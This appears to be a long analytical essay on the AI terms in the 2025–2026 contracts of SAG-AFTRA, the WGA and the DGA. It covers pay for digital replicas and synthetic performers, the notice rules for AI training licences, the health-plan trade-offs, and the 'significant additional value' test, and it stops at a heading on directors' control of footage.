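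The performer can agree in advance to future advertisements, but only for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start within the period when the advertiser may use the original commercial, normally 24 months. When that period ends, the advertiser has 90 days to delete the replica and certify the deletion, unless the performer agrees to let it keep the file longer. A strike under the contract automatically suspends consent to new replica performances, without the repayment that the game companies had wanted.

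Advertisers also pay more in session fees for a replica than for a person. They owe at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial with a replica performance, plus the usual payments for showing the commercial and holding it for further use. They can credit one session fee against the payments for use, and they owe no extra session pay if the performer's existing fee covered the work.

#### Does a synthetic performer trigger a payment?

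If a synthetic actor appears in a commercial alongside at least one human on-camera principal, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions on those fees. It must also pay minimum use and holding fees if a human in the same role would have earned them. The whole payment goes to the benefit funds rather than to any individual actor, according to the union's summary (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The union later sought a payment for synthetic actors in film as well.

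The contribution rate is 19.95% for companies that authorise the JPC to bargain for them and 23.5% for others. The session part is therefore about 1.8 session fees for a JPC company. If the advertisement ran on streaming platforms for a year, the on-camera use fee would add $10,000, before any holding fees.

The memorandum's sentence on this payment is somewhat ambiguous. An advertiser might read it as requiring only a percentage contribution on the use fee, which would reduce that $10,000 to $1,995. The union's summary seems to treat the use fee itself as part of the payment, which is the more natural reading because the aim was to price a synthetic performer like a human one.

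The minimum depends on how the advertiser creates the figure and who else appears:

| On-camera figure in the commercial | Minimum payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a performer | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees | The performer |
| Synthetic alongside a human principal | 1.5 session fees, contributions on them, plus use and holding fees | The benefit funds |
| Synthetic in an all-synthetic commercial | An amount to negotiate, "if any" | The benefit funds |
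| Synthetic prompted with a performer's name, image or recording | One session fee | The performer |

The largest gap concerns commercials that use only synthetic performers. The memorandum requires good-faith negotiation over a contribution, "if any", so the contribution can be zero. The union's summary leaves out those two words. An advertiser that replaced all five actors in a commercial might negotiate a smaller total than the four fixed payments it would owe for replacing only four.

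Another rule limits this incentive by barring advertisers from using a synthetic "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. An advertiser that breaks the rule must pay the funds what a human would have earned in the role. "Materially" is a low threshold, and most advertisers considering a synthetic will have thought about the cost. But an advertiser can say that it wanted a particular look or needed the commercial quickly, and the union would need internal emails or budgets to prove otherwise. The penalty is also mild, because the advertiser gives up what it saved but pays no additional fine.

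Under the rule on prompts, if an advertiser puts a performer's photograph into a generator and the resulting figure is unrecognisable, the advertiser needs the performer's consent and must pay at least one session fee. The clause rules out any further payment under the AI section. As worded, the rule could oddly make it cheaper to use a consenting performer's photograph than to generate a synthetic performer based on no one in particular. This depends on the performer accepting the minimum, and a well-advised one would ask for more.

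The definition excludes a synthetic figure with a human voice. If an advertiser generated a doctor's face and body but hired an actor to speak the lines, it would owe the actor for the voice work and nothing for the generated figure. The definition also excludes a talking cartoon yogurt pot, because it does not give the impression of being human. The contract does not cover still images on billboards, for which the advertiser must bargain with the performer separately.

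#### Training requires the union's consent

The Commercials Contracts restrict AI training much more than the 2023 film contracts do. An advertiser may not use covered performances to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The rule applies to old performances as well as new ones.

Under the clause, advertisers can still transfer their rights in a commercial to another company, and they are then no longer responsible for it under the AI section. According to the union's summary, a company that takes over a commercial with a replica must accept the contract's AI duties. This protects performers if the new owner honours the transfer agreement, but the union may have to pursue a company it has never bargained with.

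## 2025 to April 2026: AI training licences and the writers' second contract

In 2025, advertisers agreed to get SAG-AFTRA's consent before anyone trained AI on its members' commercials. Neither the actors nor the writers had such a rule in their studio contracts at the time. No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future* reports that SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said the union would have liked one in its 2023 film contract but could not get it.

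The writers' 2023 contract had left disputes over AI training to the courts, so a studio could sell thousands of scripts to an AI company without telling the writers.

### Subtitles, lawsuits and the first deals

In November 2024, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and other companies had trained AI on a collection of subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Subtitles contain nearly all of a script's dialogue but not its scene descriptions.

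The following month the WGA wrote to the major studios, urging them to sue. The guild's magazine, Written By, summed up the request as a call to "come off the sidelines", and described generative models as "built on the mass theft of writers' work". The guild needed the studios' help because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. In September, Warner Bros. Discovery also sued Midjourney, and all three studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company with a video generator. The guild had wanted lawsuits, but these centred on pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Superman, and any damages would go to the studios.

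Studios can sell licences to AI companies as well as sue them, and at that point their interests begin to diverge from the writers'. In an early deal in September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film library, for Lionsgate's own use. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would let users create clips with more than 200 Disney characters, and that Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That partnership had collapsed by the time the writers settled in April 2026, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*.

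### What the writers asked for and what they got

The guild wanted "a compensation model", a rule on what writers would earn when a studio licensed their work to an AI company. People on the studios' side told TheWrap that this would meet "significant pushback".

The guild did not get the payment rule. The memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2026) covers AI, the guild's proposal number 39, in less than a page. It keeps the 2023 rules and adds a paragraph to Article 72 requiring a company to give the guild written notice of certain training licences. If the guild asks, the company must then meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

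A company owes notice only if its licence meets all of these conditions:

- The licence goes to a third party that is not affiliated with the company.
- The company is to receive compensation for it.
- It covers the use of "literary material covered by this Agreement".
- The material will train a generative AI system that is both "public-facing" and "commercially available".
- The purpose is to create new outputs.

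The WGA describes these terms less precisely than the memorandum does. Its summary of the deal refers to licences to train "a commercial GAI system" and omits the conditions about affiliates, compensation and public access. WGA's *Know Your Rights* tells members that companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers", which suggests that the notice must state any payment. The memorandum lists remuneration as a subject for the later meeting. It does not specify what the notice must contain, so a company could arguably comply without naming the buyer, the scripts or the price.

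### Training that requires no notice

A studio that trains its own model on its scripts does not have to notify the guild under the new paragraph, because it has licensed nothing to a third party. The exception for affiliates matters because Amazon and Apple make programmes under the writers' contract and also develop AI. If Amazon's studio let another Amazon division train a public chatbot on its scripts, the guild would have no right to notice.

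The older twice-yearly meetings might not reveal that use either. They cover a company's use of generative AI "in motion picture development and production", which doesn't include a chatbot for the general public. They would cover a private model that a studio used to develop films, but only if the guild asked for a meeting.

The Lionsgate deal would probably not trigger notice if a studio signed it today, because Runway was to build a model for one customer and the system would not be public-facing. A deal like Disney's with OpenAI is harder to classify, because permission to generate a character is different from permission to train on the scripts that feature the character. The guild would have to see the contract to know whether it allowed both.

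The condition about compensation could also cause disputes, because the memorandum does not address settlements. Suppose a studio settled a lawsuit against an AI company by accepting a payment and letting the company keep the model it had already trained. The guild could call the payment a licence fee, while the studio could call it damages for past copying.

#### Finished films and old scripts

According to the guild's summary, the rule applies to "writers' scripts or the produced projects based on those scripts". The memorandum mentions only literary material, and it prevails over the summary, so the guild cannot rely on its own broader wording. A studio that licensed finished films to a video generator could argue that it had licensed no literary material. The guild could answer that a film contains the script's story and dialogue. That answer seems strong if the system is trained on the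 soundtrack and weaker if it is trained only on the pictures.

It is also uncertain how far back the rule reaches. Article 72 denies AI text the status of literary material under "this or any prior MBA", but the new paragraph refers only to material covered by "this Agreement". Elsewhere, the 2026 contract limits its terms on minimum pay and rights in material to scripts written under recent contracts. A studio might therefore argue that the notice rule does not cover scripts from the 1990s.

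The guild could reply that that limit does not apply, because a duty to give notice sets neither pay nor rights. This reply is reasonable, though four more words in the rule would have prevented the dispute. The studio's reading would also defeat much of the rule's purpose, since most of a film library is old.

### A right to a meeting

The word "discuss" creates no right to payment, and the phrase "if any" makes this explicit. A company could comply with the paragraph by giving notice, attending a meeting and offering the writers nothing. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reasonably described the new terms as making it "slightly more onerous" for studios to license writers' work.

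The guild might try to get more through labour law. The paragraph preserves both sides' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, so the guild could argue that a share of licence income is a form of pay and that the company must bargain over it. The company could answer that the parties had already bargained over licences and agreed to hold a discussion, and the memorandum does not settle which side would be right.

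If a company concealed a licence, the guild could probably take the matter to arbitration. The licence paragraph does not exclude arbitration, whereas a clause in the same memorandum about producers who ask for unpaid rewrites expressly does. But an arbitrator would struggle to set damages for the breach, because the meeting the guild missed might have produced no money.

The guild would still learn from a notice that a market for scripts existed, and perhaps who was buying. The 2023 contract lets writers argue that they kept the right to control training, and after a notice they would know when to make that claim. The paragraph attaches a confidentiality condition to the meeting but not to the notice, so the guild could argue that it was free to tell members that a licence existed. However, the paragraph sets no deadline for notice and requires it if a company "grants" a licence, which suggests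 that the guild may learn of a deal only after the company has signed it.

### The actors' and directors' versions

The studios gave the actors a nearly identical clause a month later. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must notify SAG-AFTRA when it grants a paid licence to an unaffiliated company that will train a public-facing, commercially available system. The union may then ask to discuss the licence and "remuneration, if any".

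The actors' clause differs mainly in covering performances in "photography and/or soundtrack". A licence for finished films clearly triggers it, whereas the writers would have to argue that those films count as literary material. The table applies both clauses to some possible arrangements.

| What the studio does | Notice to the writers' guild | Notice to the actors' union |
|---|---|---|
| Sells scripts and finished films to an outside company for a public AI system | Yes | Yes |
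| Sells only finished films for the same purpose | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Sells only scripts that nobody has filmed | Yes | No |
| Trains its own model on its library | No | No |
| Lets an affiliated company train on its library | No | No |
| Has an outside company build a private model for the studio | No | No |

In 2023 the studios had promised the actors and directors, but not the writers, that they would discuss payment for AI training. The promise to the actors was not limited to outside licences, so it could also cover a studio's own model.

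The directors' 2026 contract also adds "transparency obligations" about licensing covered work to train commercial systems, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The law firm does not mention a guaranteed payment. The DGA (2026) left licences out of its list of highlights and emphasised directors' control of AI-generated footage, so the guild does not seem to have considered the licence terms a major gain.

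### The health plan and the four-year term

Most of the money in the writers' deal went to health insurance. Writers move between short jobs, so they get coverage from a joint fund, and companies pay into it a percentage of what each writer earns. According to the WGA, the cost of its in-network care had risen by 13% a year since 2019, while the industry was offering fewer jobs. A writer qualified for coverage by earning $46,759 in a year, but had to earn nearly $190,000 for the companies' contributions to cover the average cost of care.

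The companies agreed to raise their contribution rate from 13% of pay to 16.25% in the first year and 16.75% in the second, and to pay it on more of a writer's earnings. For a screenwriter earning $400,000 on one film, the contribution would rise from $32,500 under the old contract to $52,813 under a contract signed in the first year, and to $67,000 from May 2028.

The guild expected at least $321 million in additional funding over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies and the rest from money meant for parental leave. The increases it negotiated in 2017 were projected to be worth $66 million over three years.

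Writers also accepted less generous health coverage. The annual limit on what a patient pays for in-network care will rise from $1,000 to $2,500 in 2027, and the fund will start charging members a monthly premium. From July 2027, a writer must earn $53,773 to qualify, 10% more than under the old formula. Under the memorandum, the companies would contribute more only if the fund's trustees adopted the benefit changes.

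An insider told TheWrap that the two sides turned to the health plan immediately, and that the studios were expected to demand a longer contract in return for much higher contributions. Hollywood unions had usually bargained every three years since the 1940s, which let them respond to television syndication, home video and streaming as they developed. The extra year meant that if the market for AI training data grew quickly, the writers would have to wait until 2030 to strike for a share of it.

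TheWrap credited the speed of the three-week talks partly to Greg Hessinger, the studios' new chief negotiator, who had once run the Screen Actors Guild. The writers' guild was facing a strike by its own 115 unionised staff, who had been out since mid-February and picketed outside the building where the guild was bargaining.

### Did the writers trade AI for health money?

It is plausible that the guild gave up payment for training licences in exchange for money for its health fund. It entered the talks wanting both licence payments and a rescue of the fund. It left with hundreds of millions of dollars for the fund and a right to a meeting about licences. Its statement announcing the deal, quoted by Ulaby, put the health plan first and did not mention AI. The studios had an obvious reason to prefer that outcome, because the cost of a health contribution is fairly predictable and the cost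 of giving up a permanent share of a new market is not.

But nobody has produced evidence of a direct exchange. The writers reportedly accepted a longer contract in return for health plan money. They also seem to have paid for the health plan partly through smaller raises. Most of their minimums will rise by about 10.9% over the contract, compared with 12.6% for the actors.

The other unions' results also weaken the idea of a special trade. All three contracts address training licences, and the actors and writers obtained almost the same clause. This suggests that the studios decided what they would concede on licences and offered it to every union. A trade is still possible, because the other unions also wanted benefit money. The directors, for example, won a 24% increase in health contributions (Fuster, 2026, *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details, Including 24% Increase in Health Plan*).

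The guild's leaders presented the contract as a success in a bad market. Michele Mulroney, president of WGA West, said that writers had put the fund back on "a sustainable path" despite "industry contraction and runaway healthcare cost inflation", and had built on the gains of the 2023 strike. Tom Fontana, president of WGA East, said that the guilds would now enforce the contract and "monitor the industry trends around streaming and AI". The WGA announcement that quoted them listed better streaming residuals and a new minimum for complete rewrites among the gains, but not the licence clause.

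With fewer writers working, a threat to strike over licence income would have been hard to sustain, especially when members risked losing their health coverage. The guild may have decided to accept a small right and leave a larger one for later. How much income writers lose by waiting depends on how many licences the studios sign before 2030.

Members approved the contract on 24 April, with 90.38% voting in favour. A writer who thought the licence clause was too weak could vote against it only by also voting against the health funding.

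## September 2025 to June 2026: AI-generated actors and the actors' second contract

The actors' union resumed talks with the studios on 27 April 2026, three days after the writers approved their contract. One of the hardest remaining issues was AI-generated actors. The 2023 consent rules protect performers whose face or voice a studio copies, but generative AI can also produce a convincing human figure that isn't a copy of any particular person, so there is no one to ask for consent. The term for such a figure is "synthetic performer" in the 2023 contract and "Synthetic" in the 2026 contract.

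### Tilly Norwood

When SAG-AFTRA explained the 2023 rule to members in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. That changed in September 2025 with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character presented as an actress. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, the controversy was over whether such a character might gain representation in Hollywood, as a human actor would.

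SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on the work of countless performers, without their permission and without pay. In the statement, reproduced in Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025), the union also reminded signatory producers that their contracts "generally require notice and bargaining" before they use a synthetic performer.

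The reminder was accurate, but the duty was light. A producer did not have to give a reason for using the synthetic, and although it had to bargain over "consideration", it could end up giving none. The union pointed out in its 2024 bulletin that "consideration" has a broader legal meaning than pay, so it could have asked for something else, such as a promise to cast a human in another part, but it had no guarantee of getting it.

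The union could do even less about its complaint over training through its contract with the studios, because technology companies that train video generators on films usually have not signed it. The union could, however, negotiate the price or conditions of using a synthetic performer in a studio's film.

### The "Tilly tax"

Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a charge on the use of AI-generated actors. Under the proposal described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a production would pay into a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member to play the role. The idea became known as the "Tilly tax". It would have removed much of the saving from using an AI-generated actor, as the writers' contract does for AI drafts.

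For a small part that would need an actor on three separate days, the producer would have owed the fund $3,849, based on the minimum day rate of $1,283 in force since July 2026. The producer might still have saved on travel, costumes and overtime.

A leading role is harder to price because each star's agent negotiates a separate fee. The producer could have argued for the union minimum, and the union could have argued for the fee of a comparable star. On an expensive film, those figures could be millions of dollars apart.

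The union had a precedent in its 2025 advertising contracts, which required a payment to the benefit funds when a synthetic performer appeared beside a human principal. But two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider such a payment because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had resisted AI terms in 2023 for a similar reason.

This is not a very convincing reason to refuse a tax, since a company that never used synthetics would never have to pay it. The studios had also accepted a rule on synthetics in 2023, when their use was even more hypothetical. A worry about precedent would better explain the studios' position. A price agreed in 2026 would have lasted until 2030, and other unions might have asked for a similar payment whenever software did the work of an illustrator or an editor.

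A tax would also have had a drawback for actors, because a studio that paid the fixed fee would have needed no further justification and could have used as many synthetic performers as it could afford.

### What counts as a synthetic

In its summary of the 2026 deal, the Association of Talent Agents lists several conditions, all of which a figure must meet to be a Synthetic.

| Condition | A figure that does not meet it | Terms that apply instead |
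|---|---|---|
| Generative AI created it | A digital human that artists model and animate with older tools | None on synthetics |
| The producer has hired no human performer for the role | A generated figure that follows a hired actor's recorded movements | The actor's ordinary terms |
| The producer intends it to seem like a human performer, and it clearly does | A talking dragon or a cartoon child | None on synthetics |
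| Nobody can recognise it as a particular real performer | A younger version of a retired star | The rules on digital replicas |
| No human provides its voice | A generated face and body with an actor's voice | The voice actor's ordinary terms |

The condition about the voice leaves the largest gap. The union's 2024 bulletin confirms that a character "voiced by a live performer" was not a synthetic performer under the 2023 contract either. A studio can therefore generate a character's face and body and hire somebody to record the lines without having to notify the union. An actor still gets work, but it may be an afternoon of recording instead of several days on set.

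The condition about appearance matters most in fantasy and science fiction. If a studio generates an orc that an actor in heavy make-up would once have played, the union could argue that it looks like a human performer in make-up and therefore meets the definition. But the studios' new commitments apply only to a synthetic in "a human role that would otherwise be performed by a human", and an orc is hard to describe as a human role. Actors who specialise in playing creatures therefore probably gained little.

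The same condition could, oddly, exempt bad work. If a studio wants a lifelike waiter but its software produces an artificial-looking one, the figure may not create a "clear impression" of a human performer, so the studio could argue that the rule does not apply. This should matter less as the software improves.

Some AI-generated figures resemble a real person only in part. According to the union's bulletin, a company needs a performer's consent if it puts the performer's name and a facial feature into a prompt and the result has that person's recognisable eyes, nose, ears or mouth. Asking a generator for a named star's smile would require the star's permission. The rule would not apply if the generator produced the same smile without such a prompt, because it had been trained on the star's films. SAG-AFTRA's objection to Tilly Norwood was close to this second case, since it concerned training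 rather than a prompt.

### The 2026 rule on synthetics

The new contract keeps the duty to notify and bargain, and it adds commitments about when a studio may use a synthetic at all.

#### A preference for human performers

The studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to do the work the contracts cover. TheWrap reports a promise to keep using union performers "overwhelmingly", but that word does not appear in the Association of Talent Agents' summary. Neither version sets a number, so a studio could put a synthetic performer in one supporting role in every film and still use human actors overwhelmingly. The principle is more useful as guidance for an arbitrator deciding a close case.

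#### "Significant additional value"

The main commitment is that producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* also describes this as a statement of intent. Such a statement is usually weak because a company can change its mind, but the union may take a violation of any of these commitments to arbitration. That right would be almost worthless if a change of mind were a good defence.

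Insiders told TheWrap that the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". An arbitrator could still draw some limits from the wording. A synthetic that only equals a human actor adds nothing, and a trivial advantage is not significant. The value must also be "to the motion picture", which suggests that saving money is not enough. A producer might answer that money saved on the cast pays for better effects, which the audience will see. If an arbitrator accepted this, nearly any synthetic that was cheaper than an actor would pass the test.

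#### The comparison with a digital replica

The producer must show that the synthetic adds significant value over both a live actor and a digital replica. This requirement is probably the union's best gain on synthetics. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers tend to justify synthetics by pointing to things that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human to do. A replica of a real actor can also be shown doing such things, like falling off a building, but the actor must consent and has a right to be paid.

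Crabtree-Ireland said there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If that is right, few synthetics will pass the test. A studio can reuse a synthetic for years without asking anybody, which is its obvious advantage, but this benefits the studio more than it benefits any one film. Crabtree-Ireland did suggest that producers might be able to justify one use, playing a character who is synthetic in the story.

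The comparison also has a drawback for working actors, because it encourages a studio to use a replica where it might have used a synthetic. A replica earns money for the person it copies, but it can still replace a stunt performer or days on set. Some performers would earn nothing extra because their fees already cover the replica's work.

#### Notice, arbitration and damages

Producers also commit to what the Association of Talent Agents calls "a strict notice and bargaining schedule". The process applies when a producer "seeks to use" a synthetic in a human role, according to Jackson Lewis, so the producer has to start it before putting the synthetic in a film. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, including any arbitration.

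TheWrap describes arbitration as the next step if the two sides cannot agree, whereas according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, the union may arbitrate if the producer violates one of the commitments. A studio could bargain properly, fail to reach an agreement and still win because its synthetic performer did improve the film. It could also lose, despite having an excellent reason for using a synthetic performer, because it never told the union.

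The damages may exceed what a human would have earned in the role. Without that term, a studio that broke the rule might have owed only what it would have paid to hire an actor. But because the wording is that damages will "not necessarily" stop at that amount, an arbitrator may still award only an actor's pay. The summary gives no formula for a larger sum and mentions no power to make a studio remove the figure from the film.

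### How the rule would work for one role

Suppose a studio is preparing a thriller with a hotel receptionist who appears on three shooting days. It wants to generate the receptionist's appearance and voice, which would save the $3,849 minimum. The figure looks human and resembles no known actor, so it is a Synthetic, and a receptionist is a human role.

If the process takes a month and filming starts on 1 October, the studio needs to notify SAG-AFTRA by about 1 September. In the talks, it might argue that a generated receptionist would let the director change lines and expressions until the week of release. The union would reply that a replica of a real actor could do the same. The studio would probably lose that argument, because it has named an advantage over a live actor but none over a replica.

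The producer could then hire an actor, or offer the union something in return for its agreement. If the producer insisted on using the synthetic performer and an arbitrator ruled against it, the damages might well exceed $3,849. The wait could be more expensive than either, especially if the production had already booked the hotel. For a small part like this one, the trouble outweighs the saving, so most producers would cast an actor.

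The studio would have a stronger case if the plot revealed that the receptionist is a computer program, because the director may then want a face that never looks quite right. The union could answer that human actors have often played machines and that effects artists can distort a replica too, so either side could win.

The studio could also avoid these requirements more easily by hiring an actor for one day to record the receptionist's lines, because the figure would then no longer be a Synthetic. The studio would pay $1,283, which is $2,566 less than the minimum it would otherwise owe, and would not have to give notice. The union could complain that this goes against the principle favouring human performances, but the definition would support the studio.

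For a lead role that would otherwise pay a star $5 million, a studio has a much better reason to go through a month of talks and risk arbitration, particularly if it hopes to use the same synthetic in several sequels. The union could also claim far more in damages, though it would have to persuade an arbitrator to award them.

### New rules for digital replicas

Most of the other AI terms in the 2026 deal fill gaps in the 2023 rules on replicas of real performers. These terms matter sooner than the rule on synthetic performers because studios already make replicas.

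#### Copies made without a scan

Studios can now make a replica of an actor from the footage they shoot for the film, without scanning the actor. An actor replicated this way might have fit neither of the two categories in the 2023 contract, because one mentioned the performer's physical participation and the other excluded anyone employed for the role.

In its 2024 bulletin on replicas, SAG-AFTRA told members only that they "might be asked to participate" in making one, which suggests the union did not think a scan was essential. The 2026 contract makes clear that a replica of this kind is employment-based, with all the protections that follow, for background actors as well as principals.

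A producer that wants a scan for such a replica must now have an "articulable business reason". It does not have to disclose the reason automatically, and the standard is low. "We may need extra shots after the set has gone" would probably meet it. The rule should make it harder for a production to scan every extra out of habit, but only if someone asks for the reason.

#### Which script counts

The 2023 exception for alterations that match how a work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" did not specify which script counted. A studio could have filmed a character denying a murder, rewritten the scene as a confession and then claimed that the altered version matched the script.

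Now "scripted" refers only to a script that the performer received on or before the last day they performed the scene. Drafts the performer never saw and later rewrites do not count. The new wording may still let a studio choose among several versions if it hands them all out in advance. If an actor received both the denial and the confession before filming, the studio could say that either was "scripted". Actors and their agents will have to pay attention to alternative pages.

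#### A minimum for independently created replicas

The union's 2023 contract required the performer's consent for replicas that a studio makes from other material or obtains ready-made, for example from the performer. It set no minimum fee or residuals for them. The new contract sets the day performer rate as the minimum for using such a replica, and the performer also receives residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance.

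The Association of Talent Agents describes this as a minimum payment for "use". It does not mention counting the days the performer would have worked, which the formula for employment-based replicas does. If the contract works that way, a studio could build a replica of a retired actor, cast it as the lead and owe a minimum of $1,283. A famous actor would demand much more, while an unknown one may earn more from residuals than from the fee.

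#### Dubbing into other languages

The 2023 contract let a studio use a replica to make an actor speak another language without the actor's consent. The new contract requires consent, but only for films and programmes that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A studio that starts filming in June 2027 can still use a replica to dub its star into Japanese in 2028 without consent, and it can do the same with everything it has already made.

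Consent lets the original actor control how they sound abroad, but it does not protect the foreign actor who would otherwise have recorded the dub. If the studio may ask for consent when it hires an actor, as it may for other uses in the same film, newcomers will find it hard to refuse.

#### Replicas during a strike

The union had told members that the 2023 contract let a studio keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented. The new rule forbids this when the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. The performer does not have to withdraw consent first, whereas video game performers have to suspend theirs.

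Those two conditions limit the rule. A studio could still make changes that never need consent, such as cleaning up a recording, and could presumably use the replica of an actor who had no right to stop work. The rule is most likely to matter when the contract expires on 30 June 2030. It should still protect actors who strike after that date, because a contract's terms normally continue while the two sides bargain for a new one.

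#### Security and sale

Producers must limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised use or copying. A studio would break this rule by leaving a star's scan on an open server, but might not if a sophisticated hack got past sensible precautions.

The film contract has a stricter rule on transfers than the advertising contract. If a studio sells a replica to another company, the studio remains responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow them, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and may not withhold approval unreasonably. In advertising, a company can transfer a commercial and stop being responsible for it under the AI terms. An actor whose studio sells its assets in a bankruptcy or merger is therefore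 better off under the film contract, as long as the company still responsible has money.

#### Children, fingerprints and auditions

A producer may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sex. It also may not use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the film, except where security equipment on the set needs them.

Under the casting terms, a producer may now use an audition recording, including one an actor makes at home, only for casting. Studios receive a great many of these recordings, which capture faces and voices in close-up and would make good training material for an AI system. Read literally, the rule forbids using them for training. That is stronger protection than actors got for their finished performances, for which the new training clause gives the union only notice of certain licences and a meeting.

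### Does an undefined test deter studios?

Crabtree-Ireland defended the vague wording as useful to the union. He told TheWrap that companies probably feel as uncertain about AI as actors do, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A company that uses a synthetic, he said, risks an arbitrator disagreeing about its value. The union expects the process to discourage synthetics in film much as the fixed payment does in advertising. According to RedShark News, union president Sean Astin said the terms were "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve".

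Critics inside the union objected to the phrase "significant additional value", according to the same report. According to an IndieWire analysis summarised in FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, some actors would regard "anything short of an outright ban" as a failure. The contract contains no ban, and TheWrap thought that no union could have negotiated one while studios were increasingly experimenting with the technology.

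Crabtree-Ireland's argument holds as long as nobody has tested the phrase. A studio's lawyers can't promise that a synthetic will pass, and a cautious producer won't want to find out a month before filming. But the first arbitration will remove some of the uncertainty. If the arbitrator accepts a weak justification, other studios will copy it, while a strict ruling could turn the rule into something close to a ban for roles that a replica could play. Much depends on which case comes first, and the studios have some control over that because they decide which synthetics to propose.

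The union also does not know what an arbitrator would award, so it might accept a modest settlement. A tax would have given it a fixed sum without requiring it to prove anything. I expect the test to keep synthetics out of minor roles better than a tax would, but to be less reliable against a studio that wants to build a series around a synthetic.

Ivy Kagan Bierman, the labour lawyer who had defended the directors' consultation clause in 2023, told TheWrap that the rule allowed the two sides to discuss real projects as the technology developed, and that it laid the groundwork for something more concrete in the next contract "if needed". But the next contract is four years away. Some members did not want to be locked into such a long deal while AI was moving so fast, according to Media City Groove (2026), citing the newsletter The Dailies. An undefined phrase can at least cover uses that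 nobody foresaw in 2026, which a precise one might not.

The harshest criticism came from the left. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), Marc Wells called the 2026 settlements a surrender. The Hollywood Reporter had attributed the calm to shrinking employment, the unions' need for health-plan money and new leaders on both sides, but Wells replied that bad conditions were a reason for workers to fight. The Associated Press, in the Winnipeg Free Press, also wrote that a walkout "never seemed to be in the cards". In SAG-AFTRA's magazine, Astin said the committee pressed the studios for "sound reasons" whenever they refused a proposal.

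Wells has a point that the studios had little to fear from a union that nobody expected to strike, but a strike might not have won a ban. The actors struck for 118 days in 2023, when the industry employed more people, and won only a right to notice and bargaining over synthetics.

### The vote

Members voted from 14 May to 4 June 2026. They approved the contract by 91.42% to 8.58%, with 19.25% of ballots returned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Approval was higher than the 78.33% of 2023, but turnout was about half the 2023 level, so the share of eligible members who voted for the contract fell from about 30% to roughly 18%.

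Members voted on the rule for synthetics together with annual raises of 3% and larger payments from successful streaming shows, so the result doesn't measure support for the rule alone. *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026), a republished union release, says the package also included a plan to merge two pension funds, which the union had wanted since SAG and AFTRA combined in 2012. The low turnout may mean that most members were content, or that they saw no realistic alternative. The contract took effect on 1 July.

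## June 2026: directors and control of AI-generated footage

The directors were the last of the three guilds to bargain in 2026. Their talks with the AMPTP opened on 11 May, nine days after the actors reached their tentative deal, and led to an agreement on 9 June, three weeks before the old contract expired. The DGA had gone first in 2014, 2017 and 2020, but in 2026 the actors did, partly to have more time for subjects such as AI, according to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle*. By May the studios had agreed with both other unions on a four-year term and a clause on AI training licences, and the directors accepted a version of each.

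These were the guild's first talks under the director Christopher Nolan, who became its president in September 2025 (Associated Press, *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers*, 2026). Nolan's three named priorities were the health plan, jobs, and members' security as AI spread. Before the talks, Avnet and Gaviola told members in *A 2026 Negotiations Update* (2026) that falling production and studio mergers would shape the negotiations.

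The health plan got the most measurable gain. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, the studios' contribution rises from 11.25% of pay to 13.5% in the first year and 14% in the second. By the second year, a company contributes an extra $2,750 for every $100,000 of pay that counts toward the plan. Voting closed on 25 June, and the DGA announced that members had ratified the contract "overwhelmingly". It gave no vote count, so the result is hard to compare with the 87% approval of 2023.

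### Why directors bargained over authority

Unlike actors, whose faces a studio can copy, directors don't appear on screen. They mostly decide what other people film, perform and edit, and the studio usually owns the result. The most immediate threat to directors from AI is therefore that a studio will have part of a film generated without involving them. A generator could also imitate a director's style, but the DGA's published highlights of the deal don't mention that.

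The guild's contract already had a long list of "creative rights" covering what a director decides, sees and has a chance to discuss. In 2026 the guild sought to ensure that they also applied to AI-generated images.

### "Footage is footage"

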